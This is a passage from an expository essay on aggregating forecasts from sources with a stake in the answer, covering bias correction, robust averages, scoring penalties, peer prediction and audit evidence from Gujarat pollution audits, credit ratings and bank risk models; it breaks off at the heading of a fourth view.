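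Some evidence suggests that the method works. The Department for Transport commissioned a study of recent railway projects that compared forecasts at several stages with the actual costs. With the additions and contingencies then in use, the estimates rose by only 7% on average across the stages, which the department considered reasonably accurate. Better planning may partly explain this result. A project may also spend more because its budget is larger, which would make the corrected estimate look more accurate than it was. HM Treasury limits this risk by telling departments that they should not normally give the contingency money to the project itself.

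### Weighting by track record

An aggregator can also give less weight to sources with poor records instead of subtracting their bias, but this wastes information when the bias is steady. If the manager's forecasts were always 10 months too short, plus or minus an honest error of 5 months, her average squared error would be 10² + 5² = 125. Weighting by past error would again give her a weight of 0.44 against the consultant, although she should get 0.80 once the company has added the 10 months. It would also leave 4.4 months of her bias in the combined forecast.

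Sources may also start forecasting for the sake of the weight. A pollster's public rating affects its future income, for instance. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, studied what happens to a standard weighting method when experts care about their weight. Every expert starts with a weight of 1, and after each event the aggregator multiplies it by

1 − η × the expert's loss

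where η is a small number such as 0.1. With honest experts, a version of this method that picks its prediction at random, in proportion to the experts' weights, does almost as well in the long run as the best expert.

Suppose that the loss is the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. An expert who believes that an event has a 49% chance and reports p expects to lose

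0.49(1 − p) + 0.51p = 0.49 + 0.02p

She reports 0 because that minimizes her expected loss. If a second expert is certain that the event will happen and reports 1, the two reports average 50%, although the experts' average belief is about 75%.

Squaring the distance, as the Brier score does, removes this incentive. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that honesty is the best strategy for experts who want more weight if and only if the weighting rule is a proper scoring rule. This holds even if the experts conspire to maximise their combined weight.

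If the aggregator's losses depend on the plain distance between her forecast and the outcome, giving experts a reason to be honest increases her worst-case loss. With the best randomised method that Roughgarden and Schrijvers found, her total loss can reach 2.62 times that of the best expert. She could bring this ratio down to 1 in every case if the experts were honest anyway, but under mild conditions no method can do so with self-interested experts. In simulations, however, the rules that encourage honesty clearly beat the standard one.

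A larger gap is that the model assumes experts care only about their weight. An interested source can accept a loss of weight to promote a particular answer, much as the forecaster on the platform could accept a small penalty for a larger side payment. With η at 0.1 and the Brier score as the loss, her shift from 70% to 90% would reduce her weight by only about 0.4% on average. A source could forecast honestly for years on questions where it has no stake and then distort the one forecast that matters to it.

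### How sources respond to correction

The main objection to correcting a source's bias is that the source may change its behaviour. Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia analysed this in *Reporting Bias* (2000), with a model of a manager who reports her firm's earnings and gains when the share price rises. She also faces a penalty for misreporting that grows with the size of the distortion.

If investors know exactly how much a manager cares about her firm's share price, they can subtract the exaggeration from her report and lose no information. She still has to exaggerate, because investors would make the same subtraction from an honest report and think her firm worse than it is. Correction therefore penalises honest sources who can't be told apart from biased ones. If a planner honestly estimates that an unusual bridge will cost £100 million, the Treasury's generic figures still raise the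 starting estimate to £166 million, and the planner might be tempted to write £60 million next time.

Investors usually don't know exactly what a manager wants. One manager may be about to sell shares, and another may be planning to stay for ten years. Investors can subtract the average bias, but they don't know how far this manager's bias differs from it. Part of any surprising report may therefore be bias, and the more uncertain investors are about her motives, the less they react to the report. In the project example, this uncertainty is the 10 months by which the manager's bias varies.

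A source gains more from shading when users rely on it more, so giving it more weight makes it shade more. Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik showed in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2022) that a user should commit in advance to giving such data less weight than will look best once the data arrive.

Suppose the company has many projects, which take 24 months on average, with a variance of 100. Each manager knows exactly how long hers will take but shades her report. The company subtracts the average bias, and what remains is the variation between managers. If reports got full weight, this variation would have a variance of 200. If they get half the weight, each manager gains half as much from every month of shading and shades half as much, so the variance falls to a quarter, or 50. When the company gives a report a weight of w and gives the rest to the average of 24 months, its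 expected squared error is

100(1 − w)² + w² × 200w²

The first term is the error from ignoring what managers know, and the second is the error from believing their shading. The total is lowest, at 37.5, when the weight is one half.

Once the reports are in, the managers can't change them. The variance from shading is 50, so the rule from the start of this section gives a weight of 100/(100 + 50), or two thirds. That would cut the company's error to 33.3. But if the company raises the weight every time, managers will expect it and shade more, which lowers the best weight again. The two sides settle at a weight of 0.59 and an error of 41.0, which is worse for the company than keeping the weight at one half.

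The company benefits only if it keeps to its rule even when the data seem to justify more trust, and only if managers believe it will. Publishing a fixed rule helps. Silver Bulletin, for example, limits the total weight of any one polling firm. The site presents the limit as a precaution against firms flooding the average with daily polls, but it also reduces what a firm gains by shading its results.

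The budget forecasts offer some evidence that shading grows with the reward. Eurozone countries have agreed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, and a government can appear to comply by forecasting a smaller deficit. Frankel found that for each percentage point GDP was above trend, these countries' two- and three-year budget forecasts were too optimistic by about 0.5% of GDP, compared with just under 0.3% in the whole sample. He concludes that leaders met their targets by changing their forecasts instead of their policies.

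Frankel's calculation has no separate term for booms in other countries, so the pact may not explain the whole figure. The United States and Britain also had large biases without being in the euro. Countries about to join are a useful comparison because their admission depended on their actual budgets, so an optimistic budget forecast gained them little. Frankel found no optimism in their budget forecasts, although their growth forecasts were too high.

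Evidence that sources undo a correction is harder to find. If British railway planners had cut their estimates to offset the official additions, final costs should have been well above the corrected figures. They were 7% above on average, which suggests that most planners did not do this. Planners probably have less freedom to adjust their estimates than a manager forecasting her own project, because other engineers can check their quantities and prices.

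### The record this method needs

A bias correction is an estimate, and one based on too few past forecasts can increase the expected error. Let b be the source's average bias and V the variance of its errors around that average. Leaving the bias in adds b² to the expected squared error, while subtracting the average miss of n past forecasts adds V/n, so subtracting is better when n is greater than V/b². For the project manager, with a bias of 10 months and a variance of 125, two past forecasts are enough. If her bias were only 2 months, with the same variance, the company would need 32.

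The company needs a longer record to set her weight, because it also has to know how much her bias varies. With ten past forecasts, its estimate of her variance would typically be off by nearly half, so her weight could easily come out anywhere between 0.35 and 0.60. Frequent pollsters have records long enough for this. Frankel's data contain about twelve one-year budget forecasts per country and only about six three-year ones, so even a finance ministry's record is thin. AI developers have published fewer forecasts that anyone can yet check.

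The past forecasts also have to resemble the new one. Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention that weather forecasters who serve the public are known to report a 5% chance of rain as 25%, because people dislike being surprised by rain. Subtracting 20 points from all their forecasts would make the higher ones less accurate, so an aggregator needs a separate correction for each range, and enough past forecasts in each range to estimate it.

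Correcting a source's bias also requires that its interests have stayed much the same, and Canada's budget forecasts show how quickly they can change. The bias in American forecasts also changed direction. The White House budget office overestimated revenues from 1986 to 1993 and then underestimated them until 1999, according to a study that Frankel cites. By 2001 the White House was forecasting surpluses totaling nearly $5 trillion over ten years, but the outlook soon turned into a deficit of about the same size. A correction based on the pessimistic forecasts of the 1990s would have raised the 2001 surplus forecast even further.

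## Second view: rely on disinterested forecasters and robust averages

People who hold the second view would leave out a source whose record is too short to show how large its bias is. They would instead ask people with nothing to gain, such as superforecasters, who have top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and combine their answers with a robust average.

This also removes the reason to shade forecasts, since a manager gains nothing by distorting one that nobody uses. But an aggregator can rarely be sure that a whole panel is disinterested. One member may own shares in the company, and another may hope to work there. The robust average is meant to limit the damage such members can do.

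### Mean, trimmed mean and median

Suppose a large panel estimates the chance that a new drug will pass its trials. The honest members' beliefs form a bell curve around 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The other members want the drug's maker to do well, and they all say 80%, which is 50 points too high.

If a fifth of the panel is interested, the mean rises by a fifth of 50 points, or 10. The interested members' forecasts are the highest fifth, so the median is the honest forecast with 50/80, or 62.5%, of the honest forecasts below it. If the honest forecasts follow a bell curve, this is about a third of a standard deviation above their average, so the median rises by only 3 points. In general, if a share s below one half is interested, the median has a fraction 0.5/(1 − s) of the honest forecasts below it.

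A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the forecasts from each end and averages the rest. The table shows how many percentage points each average moves when the trimmed mean leaves out 20% of the forecasts at each end.

| Interested share of the panel | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 20% | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 60% | 30 | 36 | 50 |

When interested forecasters make up 40% of the panel, trimming removes only half of their forecasts and also removes the lowest third of the honest ones, so the trimmed mean does no better than the plain mean. When they make up exactly half, the median falls between the two groups. When they make up more than half, the median is one of their forecasts and moves the full 50 points, so the plain mean is the least bad of the three.

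The median is most useful against large exaggerations. If the interested fifth said 100% instead of 80%, the mean would rise by 14 points and the median would not change. But if they each added only 5 points to their honest belief, the mean and the median would both rise by about 1 point. Under a proper scoring rule, small shifts also lower a forecaster's expected score less than large ones do, so scoring is a weaker deterrent to the kind of shading that the median handles worst.

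The median also wastes some information when everyone is honest. With 100 independent forecasts from the same bell curve, the mean is typically off by 1 point and the median by 1.25. The median needs about 157 forecasts to match the accuracy of a mean of 100 forecasts.

On the other hand, the median gives some forecasters less reason to exaggerate. Suppose that nine members of a panel average 30%, and that the tenth believes 40% and wants the panel's figure to be close to that. If she reports 40%, the mean is 31%, but if she reports 100%, it is 37%, which is closer to what she wants. If the panel uses the median instead and her forecast is already above it, raising her forecast changes nothing. A member who believes 20% and simply wants a high figure can still raise the median by reporting a forecast in the upper half, but only as far as the neighbouring forecasts.

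### Combining honest forecasts

Honest forecasters disagree too, and an aggregator often can't tell why. In *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018) start from a weekend when three weather services put the chance of rain in Tel Aviv at 60%, 77% and 90%. They use "robust" differently than this section does. They want a rule that works even when the aggregator doesn't know how the experts' information overlaps, but they assume all the experts are honest.

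They compare the aggregator with an imaginary observer who sees all the experts' evidence and knows how the pieces are related. The aggregator's regret is the expected squared distance between her forecast and the observer's in the worst situation she considers possible. If she always says 50%, her forecast is never more than 50 percentage points from the observer's, so her regret is at most 0.25.

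If the experts' information can overlap in any way, no rule for combining their forecasts can guarantee a smaller error. Suppose an event happens when two fair coins land differently, and each of two experts sees one coin. Both honestly say 50%, although what they saw would together reveal the answer.

The aggregator can do much better if she knows that one expert has all of the other's information and more, even if she doesn't know which expert that is. In the worst case for the plain mean, one expert knows nothing and says 50%, while the other knows the outcome and says 0% or 100%. The mean is then 25 points off, which gives a regret of 0.0625. The best possible rule has a regret of 0.0225. When two forecasts are at most 40 points apart, it weights each forecast x in proportion to

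1 / (x(1 − x))

which gives more weight to forecasts near 0% or 100%. It combines 60% and 90% into 82%, where the mean would be 75%. Arieli and colleagues found a similar guarantee, between 0.0225 and 0.0250, for two experts whose evidence is independent once the outcome is fixed.

With many such experts, the guarantee gets worse again and approaches 0.25. Suppose three quarters of a large panel say 75% and the rest say 25%. If the event's probability before any evidence was 50%, this split can mean that it will happen. If that starting probability was 70%, the same split can mean that it won't, because about 96% of the panel would have said 75% if it were going to happen. An aggregator can tell these cases apart only by knowing the starting probability as well as the forecasts.

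*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) cites a related result that, even under natural assumptions, no method of combining forecasts without further information beats following a randomly chosen expert. These results concern the worst case, so averaging may still do well on ordinary questions, but it has no general guarantee, even on a panel where nobody has a motive to mislead.

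As one remedy, Kong (2024), in *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation*, has each expert also predict what the other will say. Suppose the first expert says 70% and expects the second to say 30%, while the second says 30% and expects the first to say 30% too. If one of them has all of the other's information and more, it must be the first, and the regret falls to zero. For two experts with independent evidence, the extra question reduces the regret to at most about 0.0026.

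The aggregator can also often learn from past outcomes how best to combine forecasts from experts who share some of their evidence, as *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (Babichenko and Garber, 2018) shows. But in one of the paper's examples, no amount of past data is enough, because different evidence can produce the same forecasts. There are three clues, each right 75% of the time, and one expert sees the first two while the other sees the last two. If the middle clue points to yes and the outer two point to no, both experts forecast 50%, although the three clues together imply 25%. If every clue is reversed, both experts again forecast 50%, but the three clues imply 75%.

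Babichenko and Garber explicitly assume that their experts are "Bayesian and honest", and this assumption is still common. Tang and Zhang's *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (2026), which calls robust aggregation a predominant method, assumes that experts always report their best-effort forecast because they are professionals.

The assumption suits a disinterested panel, but these rules can be easy to exploit if a member has a stake in the answer. Under the rule that favours extreme forecasts, if an interested expert says 99% and an honest one says 50%, the combined forecast is 91%, while the plain mean would be about 75%. An interested expert can also exploit Kong's extra question. If they know that the other expert will say 30%, they can say 80%, correctly predict the 30%, and appear to be the better informed of the two.

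### When some of the experts lie

Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, do not assume that all experts are honest. In their example, five judges score an athlete, and some may have taken bribes to raise or lower the score. In their main model, each expert answers yes or no, and the honest ones are equally reliable. The dishonest experts know the truth, see everyone else's answers and can plan together.

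Suppose the aggregator knows that at most k of the experts are liars, and measures her loss by the absolute difference between her forecast and the outcome. If k is a small enough share of the panel, the best rule is to drop the k lowest and k highest answers and average the rest. For example, if seven of ten experts say yes and at most two are liars, she drops two yeses and two noes. Five of the remaining six answers are yes, so she forecasts 83%.

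The share of liars an aggregator can tolerate depends on how accurate the honest experts are. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand and honest experts are right 80% of the time, Guo and Kong's formula puts the limit at 37.5% of the panel. If honest experts are right only 60% of the time, the limit is about 17%. At these limits, the liars and the honestly mistaken experts together make up half the panel. Above them, the aggregator gets its best guarantee by ignoring the panel.

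When honest experts are right 80% of the time, the regret is 0.20 without liars and 0.27 when a fifth of the panel lies. It reaches 0.50 at the limit, which is no better than always forecasting 50%. Only the share of liars matters, so recruiting more people in the same proportions doesn't help.

The aggregator also has to know roughly how many liars there are, because her regret grows about in proportion to her error in estimating their number, k. The second view therefore still requires her to estimate how many forecasters are biased, though not how large their bias is. This may be easier, especially if she uses the median, which requires only that biased forecasters make up well under half of the group.

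Guo and Kong also tested these rules on 100 classifiers that decided whether a picture belonged to a particular class, such as cats, and then added adversaries that always contradicted the majority of the honest classifiers. Majority vote, which is the median of yes-or-no answers, was correct about 96% of the time, as was a randomised version of the trimmed mean. A single model trained on all the pictures reached 98%. The plain average worked well against a few adversaries but badly against many. This was a favourable test, because the honest classifiers were accurate and had no common motive.

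The results are much worse when experts report probabilities and some know far more than others. Suppose one expert knows that an event will happen and says 100%, the other honest experts know nothing and say 50%, and a single liar says 0%. If the event were not going to happen, the informed expert would say 0% and the liar 100%, so the aggregator would see the same set of forecasts. She can do no better than 50%, which is also the median, even with a thousand more uninformed experts.

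This leaves a large gap in the theory. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) lists among its open questions how to combine forecasts from experts who are biased or who want to influence the aggregate. Guo and Kong's liars try to make the aggregator as wrong as possible in any direction, so they are not quite like either kind of expert. An interested source usually pushes in one direction, which should make it easier to resist.

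### A panel with a shared bias

The median protects against bias only if members with a stake in the answer are a minority, and in a panel of specialists they may not be. If an aggregator asks only people who work in the drug industry, they may all gain from the same answer. The median would then include all of their shared bias, as the mean would.

Supporters of the second view reply that an aggregator shouldn't recruit such a panel, since she can choose people with no stake or mix people with opposing stakes. Suppose half of the panel on the new drug is honest, 30% say 80%, and the remaining 20% work for a rival firm and say 0%. Although half of the members have a stake, the median rises by only 2.5 points, compared with 9 for the mean. A high forecast and a low one cancel in the ranking even if one is more exaggerated, so the median shifts only because more members exaggerate upward than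 downward.

This approach handles shared motives well but is weaker against shared information. Outsiders may get most of their facts from the industry. If they all rely on the same flattering company-funded study, their median will include its error, even though none of them gains from it.

### What only the insider knows

Excluding interested sources also excludes information that only they have. In the earlier project example, the consultant's forecast is typically off by 10 months, and combining it with the manager's corrected forecast reduces the typical error to 7.5 months. Critics can also argue that the manager's forecast may be worth including even if the company has no record with which to correct it.

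Suppose the company simply averages the two forecasts. Her honest error is typically 5 months, and her unknown bias is B months. The expected squared error of the average is

B²/4 + (5² + 10²)/4

while that of the consultant alone is 10² = 100. The average is better as long as B is below about 17 months. Excluding her therefore makes sense only if her bias could plausibly be larger than that, which is a demanding condition for a project that may take two years.

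Supporters of this view reply that the company knows how much accuracy it loses by excluding her, while the error from including her has no upper limit. If her bias were 40 months, the average would typically be off by about 21 months. A company that can't rule this out may reasonably prefer the consultant's typical error of 10 months. With a larger panel, it could include her and take the median, but that would limit the influence of her knowledge as much as that of her bias.

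A better reply is to use the insider's evidence but not her forecast. A disinterested panel can ask the manager for contracts, drawings and progress reports, and make its own estimate. The manager can bias a forecast without anyone noticing, but falsifying a contract is riskier. However, she chooses what to show, and some of what she knows isn't on paper. If only she has noticed a problem with the foundations, the panel won't know to ask about it.

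## Third view: change what the source gains from, or check its work

People who hold the third view would give the manager a reason to mention the foundations herself. They argue that no formula can recover information that a source left out of its report. Suppose every manager who wants funding says 14 months, whether she privately expects 16 or 40. Adding the average error to every report gives a figure that is right on average but doesn't help the company tell quick projects from slow ones. Taking the median doesn't help either. The company will learn more only if managers gain less from saying 14, or if somebody else looks at the projects.

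### How large the penalty has to be

Let a source gain G dollars for each unit by which it raises its reported probability, where one unit is the whole distance from 0% to 100%. It also loses B dollars times the squared distance between its report and its belief. A penalty based on the Brier score has this effect on average if a completely wrong forecast costs B dollars. For a belief p and a report r, the source's expected gain from shading is

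G(r − p) − B(r − p)²

Raising the report a little further brings in G per unit and costs 2B(r − p) per unit. The source stops where the two are equal, so it reports

r = p + G/(2B)

To keep the shading to 0.05 or less, B has to be at least ten times G.

Suppose a company earns an extra $1 million for each percentage point it removes from the stated chance that its product will cause a serious accident. It shades its forecast downwards, but the calculation is the same. G is $100 million, so the penalty for a completely wrong forecast would have to be $1 billion. The tournament on AI progress mentioned earlier had $50,000 in prizes. A penalty of that size could restrain a source that gains up to $50 per percentage point, as a keen amateur might, but it is 20,000 times too small for the company, which would do best to report 0% whatever it believed.

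A lump sum for crossing a threshold is even harder to offset. If the source gains L by crossing, it will cross whenever L is more than B times the squared distance between its belief and the threshold. To deter every source whose belief is more than 0.05 away, B must be at least 400 times L.

The penalty also has to arrive. If there is only a chance q that anyone will ever compare the report with the truth, the expected penalty shrinks to q times its former size, and the shading grows to

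G/(2qB)

If q is one in five, B has to be 50 times G. Few companies could pay a penalty that large, so most practical proposals are meant to reduce G or increase q.

### Cancelling the gain

Boutilier shows how to cancel G when the decision maker knows what the expert wants. In his example, a company's chief strategy officer asks the head of a division how likely a new product is to sell well, and will fund its development if the forecast is high enough. Suppose approval is worth $20,000 to the division head. The company can pay her a bonus based on a proper scoring rule and deduct $20,000 from it if the project goes ahead. The deduction cancels her private benefit, so her total gain depends only on her accuracy. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty her best choice is a proper score minus her benefit from the decision.

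But she may prefer not to give a forecast. If she expects the company to approve the project anyway, taking part costs her $20,000. To be sure of her cooperation, the company has to raise her fixed pay by up to $20,000, which in effect is what it pays her when her forecast leads it to reject the project. This is affordable if her stake is small compared with the company's. Boutilier advises decision makers to choose experts who have small stakes, who have interests close to their own, or whom they can require to answer. A regulator who used the method on a company with hundreds of millions at stake would have to pay it hundreds of millions for an unfavorable forecast about its own product, unless the law let the regulator demand a forecast without payment.

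The company also has to know how much the project is worth to her. If it deducts $15,000 when approval is worth $20,000 to her, she still gains $5,000 by crossing the threshold. With a scoring penalty of $100,000 for a completely wrong forecast, she would misstate her probability by up to 22 percentage points. Limiting the misstatement to 5 points would require a $2 million penalty. Boutilier shows more generally that if the decision maker knows each of the expert's benefits to within a range of a given width, the expert can gain at most twice that width by misreporting.

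The company can avoid some of this cost. A false report does harm only if it changes the decision, so the scoring rule needs to be severe only near the threshold. The company could also keep the threshold secret, although an expert who can guess roughly where it is still has a reason to shade the report. Asking more experts is expensive because the amount the company must pay grows in proportion to their number, even if they all want the same thing.

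### Scoring answers against each other

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005 for questions that nobody will ever settle. It scores each person's answer by comparing it with another person's.

Suppose two engineers inspect the same bridge. An engineer who finds cracks thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will find them too, while one who finds none thinks the chance is 20%. The organiser turns the first engineer's report into a forecast of the second's, using 60% if she says "cracked" and 20% if she says "sound", and pays her more the lower the forecast's Brier score. If she has found cracks, her expected score is 0.24 when she says so and 0.40 when she says "sound". She does best to report honestly, as long as the other engineer does too.

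If both engineers always say "sound", the forecast is always 20% and neither ever reports cracks, so each loses only 0.04, while honest engineers would lose about 0.19 on average. The two don't need to conspire, because an engineer who expects her colleague to say "sound" does best to say it herself. Two engineers who work for the bridge's owner could easily come to expect this of each other.

The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, asks people to give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than people predicted. For example, if 40% of engineers call a design unsafe and the average prediction was 30%, those who said "unsafe" gain and those who said "safe" lose. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the design is unsafe therefore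 expects her colleagues to underestimate how many agree with her, which would earn her true opinion the bonus.

This method also compares the answers only with one another. If all the engineers want the design approved, and all know it, they will say "safe" and predict that everyone else will. Then no answer is more common than predicted, and the organiser sees only that they all agree. Like any payment for honesty, the bonus would also have to be large compared with what the engineers gain from approval.

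### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The alternative is to have someone else check the source's work. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting plants have had to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the plant's emissions and reports them to the state regulator. Smaller plants in the scheme chose and paid their own auditors, which were private firms. The regulator could withdraw a firm's licence for false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, which means many auditors can't have taken all the samples.

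Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the regulator at all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a random half of the plants, they chose each auditor by lottery and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants, repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually about ten days later. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

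The other plants kept the old system, but the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of them near the end of the trial. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors had reported 73% of readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the repeats. They also overstated the pollution of some very clean plants, perhaps because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

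Across all pollutants, audits under the old system overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points. The reform cut this overstatement by 23 points, about four fifths. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported readings within the limit about 18 points less often at the reformed plants, so the improvement did not come only from attracting honest auditors.

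Plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the reformed audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the regulator mostly reserves closures and power cuts for plants far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed, though the timing offers some clues. Auditors reported higher readings at the reformed plants in the first year, when accuracy didn't affect their pay. When the accuracy bonus began, readings at those plants rose by another 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. An auditor's readings under the old system also became more accurate soon after the colleges repeated one of them, which suggests that the checks had an effect of their own.

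The parts of the reform probably depended on each other. If plants had still chosen their auditors, repeat readings would have had to outweigh the business that an auditor gains by being lenient. If the researchers had only raised the fee, auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing figures. The lottery and the central fund reduced G, the repeat readings raised q, and the bonus raised B. With G so much lower, a modest B was enough. The best-paid auditors earned only 17,500 rupees (about $350) more per audit than the worst-paid. The old system, by contrast, had a severe penalty on paper but almost no chance that anyone would take a second reading.

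The reform still left gaps. Plants knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their filters that day, and even an accurate reading would then understate their usual pollution. About three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that the dirtiest plants were more likely to skip the audit under the old system. They also warned that over a longer period the people repeating the readings might collude with the auditors.

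### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit ratings come closer to showing the effect of payment alone. A rating agency grades a bond by how likely the borrower is to default. In 1970, Moody's switched from charging investors to charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

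While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the two agencies no longer differed. If the bonds had become safer, Moody's ratings should have risen as well. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. According to the 2012 journal version of their paper, the only bonds that got higher ratings were those likely to bring in higher fees and those of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain.

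*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) gives a more favourable explanation. The ratings may have risen because the agencies knew more, since a contract with an agency should encourage the issuer to share private information. In support of this, Bonsall found that issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to investor-paid ones.

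The two findings can both be true, since an agency may learn more from its clients and also inflate their ratings. Jiang and colleagues used Moody's as their benchmark, so they could show that S&P's ratings rose but not whether they became too high. The pattern across bonds suggests at least some inflation, because it is not obvious why S&P would have gained useful information only about issuers who paid more or had more to gain. Duflo and colleagues cite a later comparison by Strobl and Xia (2011) that also suggests inflation. It found that the gap between an issuer-paid and an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies was wider where the issuer-paid agency had more business to lose.

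A distortion of a fifth of a rating category seems small compared with the one in Gujarat, though the units are hard to compare. Rating agencies have some reason to be careful, because defaults are public and investors can compare the agencies' records. When ratings can be checked against an outside test, changing who pays may shift their level without making them worthless.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to agree to charge for their ratings up front. This should make it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee over a bad rating, but the issuer can still take its next bond to a different agency.

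### Banks that rate their own loans

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Under Basel II, a 2004 international agreement, large banks could use their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default to calculate how much capital they needed. Lower estimates reduced the capital required and raised shareholders' returns. Supervisors had to approve a bank's use of its models, but there was no specified penalty for a model that performed badly.

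Several banks often share one large loan, and American regulators collect each bank's estimate of the loan's risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used these data to compare fifteen banks' estimates for the same borrowers across 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median for the same loan, and another's averaged 69% above it.

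Banks with less capital relative to the riskiness of their assets tended to report lower risk. For each percentage point lower this capital ratio was, the bank's estimate of the probability of default was 0.07 percentage points lower. Over whole loan portfolios, the estimates of low-capital and high-capital banks differed by as much as one percentage point. Low estimates raise a bank's capital ratio, so they can't explain why the ratio was low.

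Even small changes in an estimate are worth money to a bank. In an example from Plosser and Santos, lowering a loan's estimated probability of default from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces the share of the loan that counts towards the capital requirement from 90% to 75%. At the basic Basel requirement of 8%, this cuts the capital needed for a $100 million loan from $7.2 million to $6 million.

Plosser and Santos also found the same relation within individual banks, which reported lower risk when their own capital ratios were lower. This makes it less likely that the relation exists only because bolder banks hold less capital and sincerely see less danger in their loans. The relation was stronger for large loans, where a low estimate saves more capital, and for loans to private companies, about which less is publicly known.

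They also looked at interest rates, which are rare evidence of what a bank believes. If a bank reports what it knows, its estimates should help explain the rates it charges. The estimates explained less at banks with little capital, so these banks probably set their rates using information they left out of their reports. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), reports the same pattern.

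But the median of the other banks is a weak benchmark. On average, only 2.4 banks reported an estimate for each loan, so the median was often just the midpoint between two estimates. If all the banks shaded their estimates equally, the comparison wouldn't reveal it. A German study by Behn and colleagues (2014), which Plosser and Santos describe, compared banks' estimates with actual defaults instead. Banks gave lower probabilities of default to loans whose capital requirement depended on their own models than to other loans, yet the first group defaulted more often. Banks can also disagree without shading their estimates. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links disagreement between banks partly to differences in their models and private information.

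Regulators have since tried to limit what a bank can gain from a low estimate. According to JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026*, the later Basel reforms restrict some of the inputs banks may use and introduce a stricter "output floor". Once the floor is fully in force, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. If the standard formula gives $100 billion and the bank's own models give $60 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion.

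G is zero for a bank below the floor, because lowering its estimate further saves it no capital. A bank above the floor can still gain by lowering its estimate. The floor also treats a bank whose loans are safe the same as one that exaggerates how safe its loans are, so it limits the damage from false reports without revealing which reports are false.

The floor has been difficult to introduce. The reforms were due to start in January 2022, but the pandemic delayed them by a year. Britain plans to apply most of its version from January 2027 (Eurofi, *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3*, 2026). In March 2026, American regulators proposed exempting banks' markets businesses from the floor, which increased pressure for similar treatment in Europe (Bloomberg Law, *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU*, 2026). *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) compares options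 for weakening the European version, of which making the temporary relief permanent would lower requirements most by 2033.

In December 2026, a senior official at the French bank regulator argued that supervisors had already dealt with the variation between banks' models by reviewing and repairing them (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). If so, checking the models has reduced the need to cap what banks gain from them. Supervisors could test the claim by again comparing different banks' estimates for the same borrowers.

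### What a second reading can reach

A second opinion is only part of the remedy. In Gujarat, a second reading helped because it was independent, the auditor couldn't predict it, and it eventually affected his pay. American regulators also had several banks' estimates of the same loan, but a bank whose estimates were always lower than the others' faced no set penalty.

Who picks the reviewer matters as much as who pays. If a regulator pays reviewers from a central fund but lets the company pick them, every reviewer still has a reason to please the company, which can pick someone else next year. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no market in which the audited party didn't hire its auditor directly. Companies usually have some say in whether they lose this right. In Gujarat, industry had gone to court, unsuccessfully, to end the audit requirement altogether.

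Keeping auditors independent also limits how well they know the client. An auditor assigned by lottery to a new plant each year can still measure smoke, but a financial auditor may need a year just to understand a client's books. For complicated work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the same auditor for several years, which gives the auditor time to learn but also time to become friendly with the client.

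Forecasts are also harder to check than measurements. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and measure nearly the same thing. Someone checking a bank's estimate that a borrower has a 1% chance of default can only repeat the analysis, and often depends on the bank for the data.

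## Fourth view: read the statement in the light of the motive

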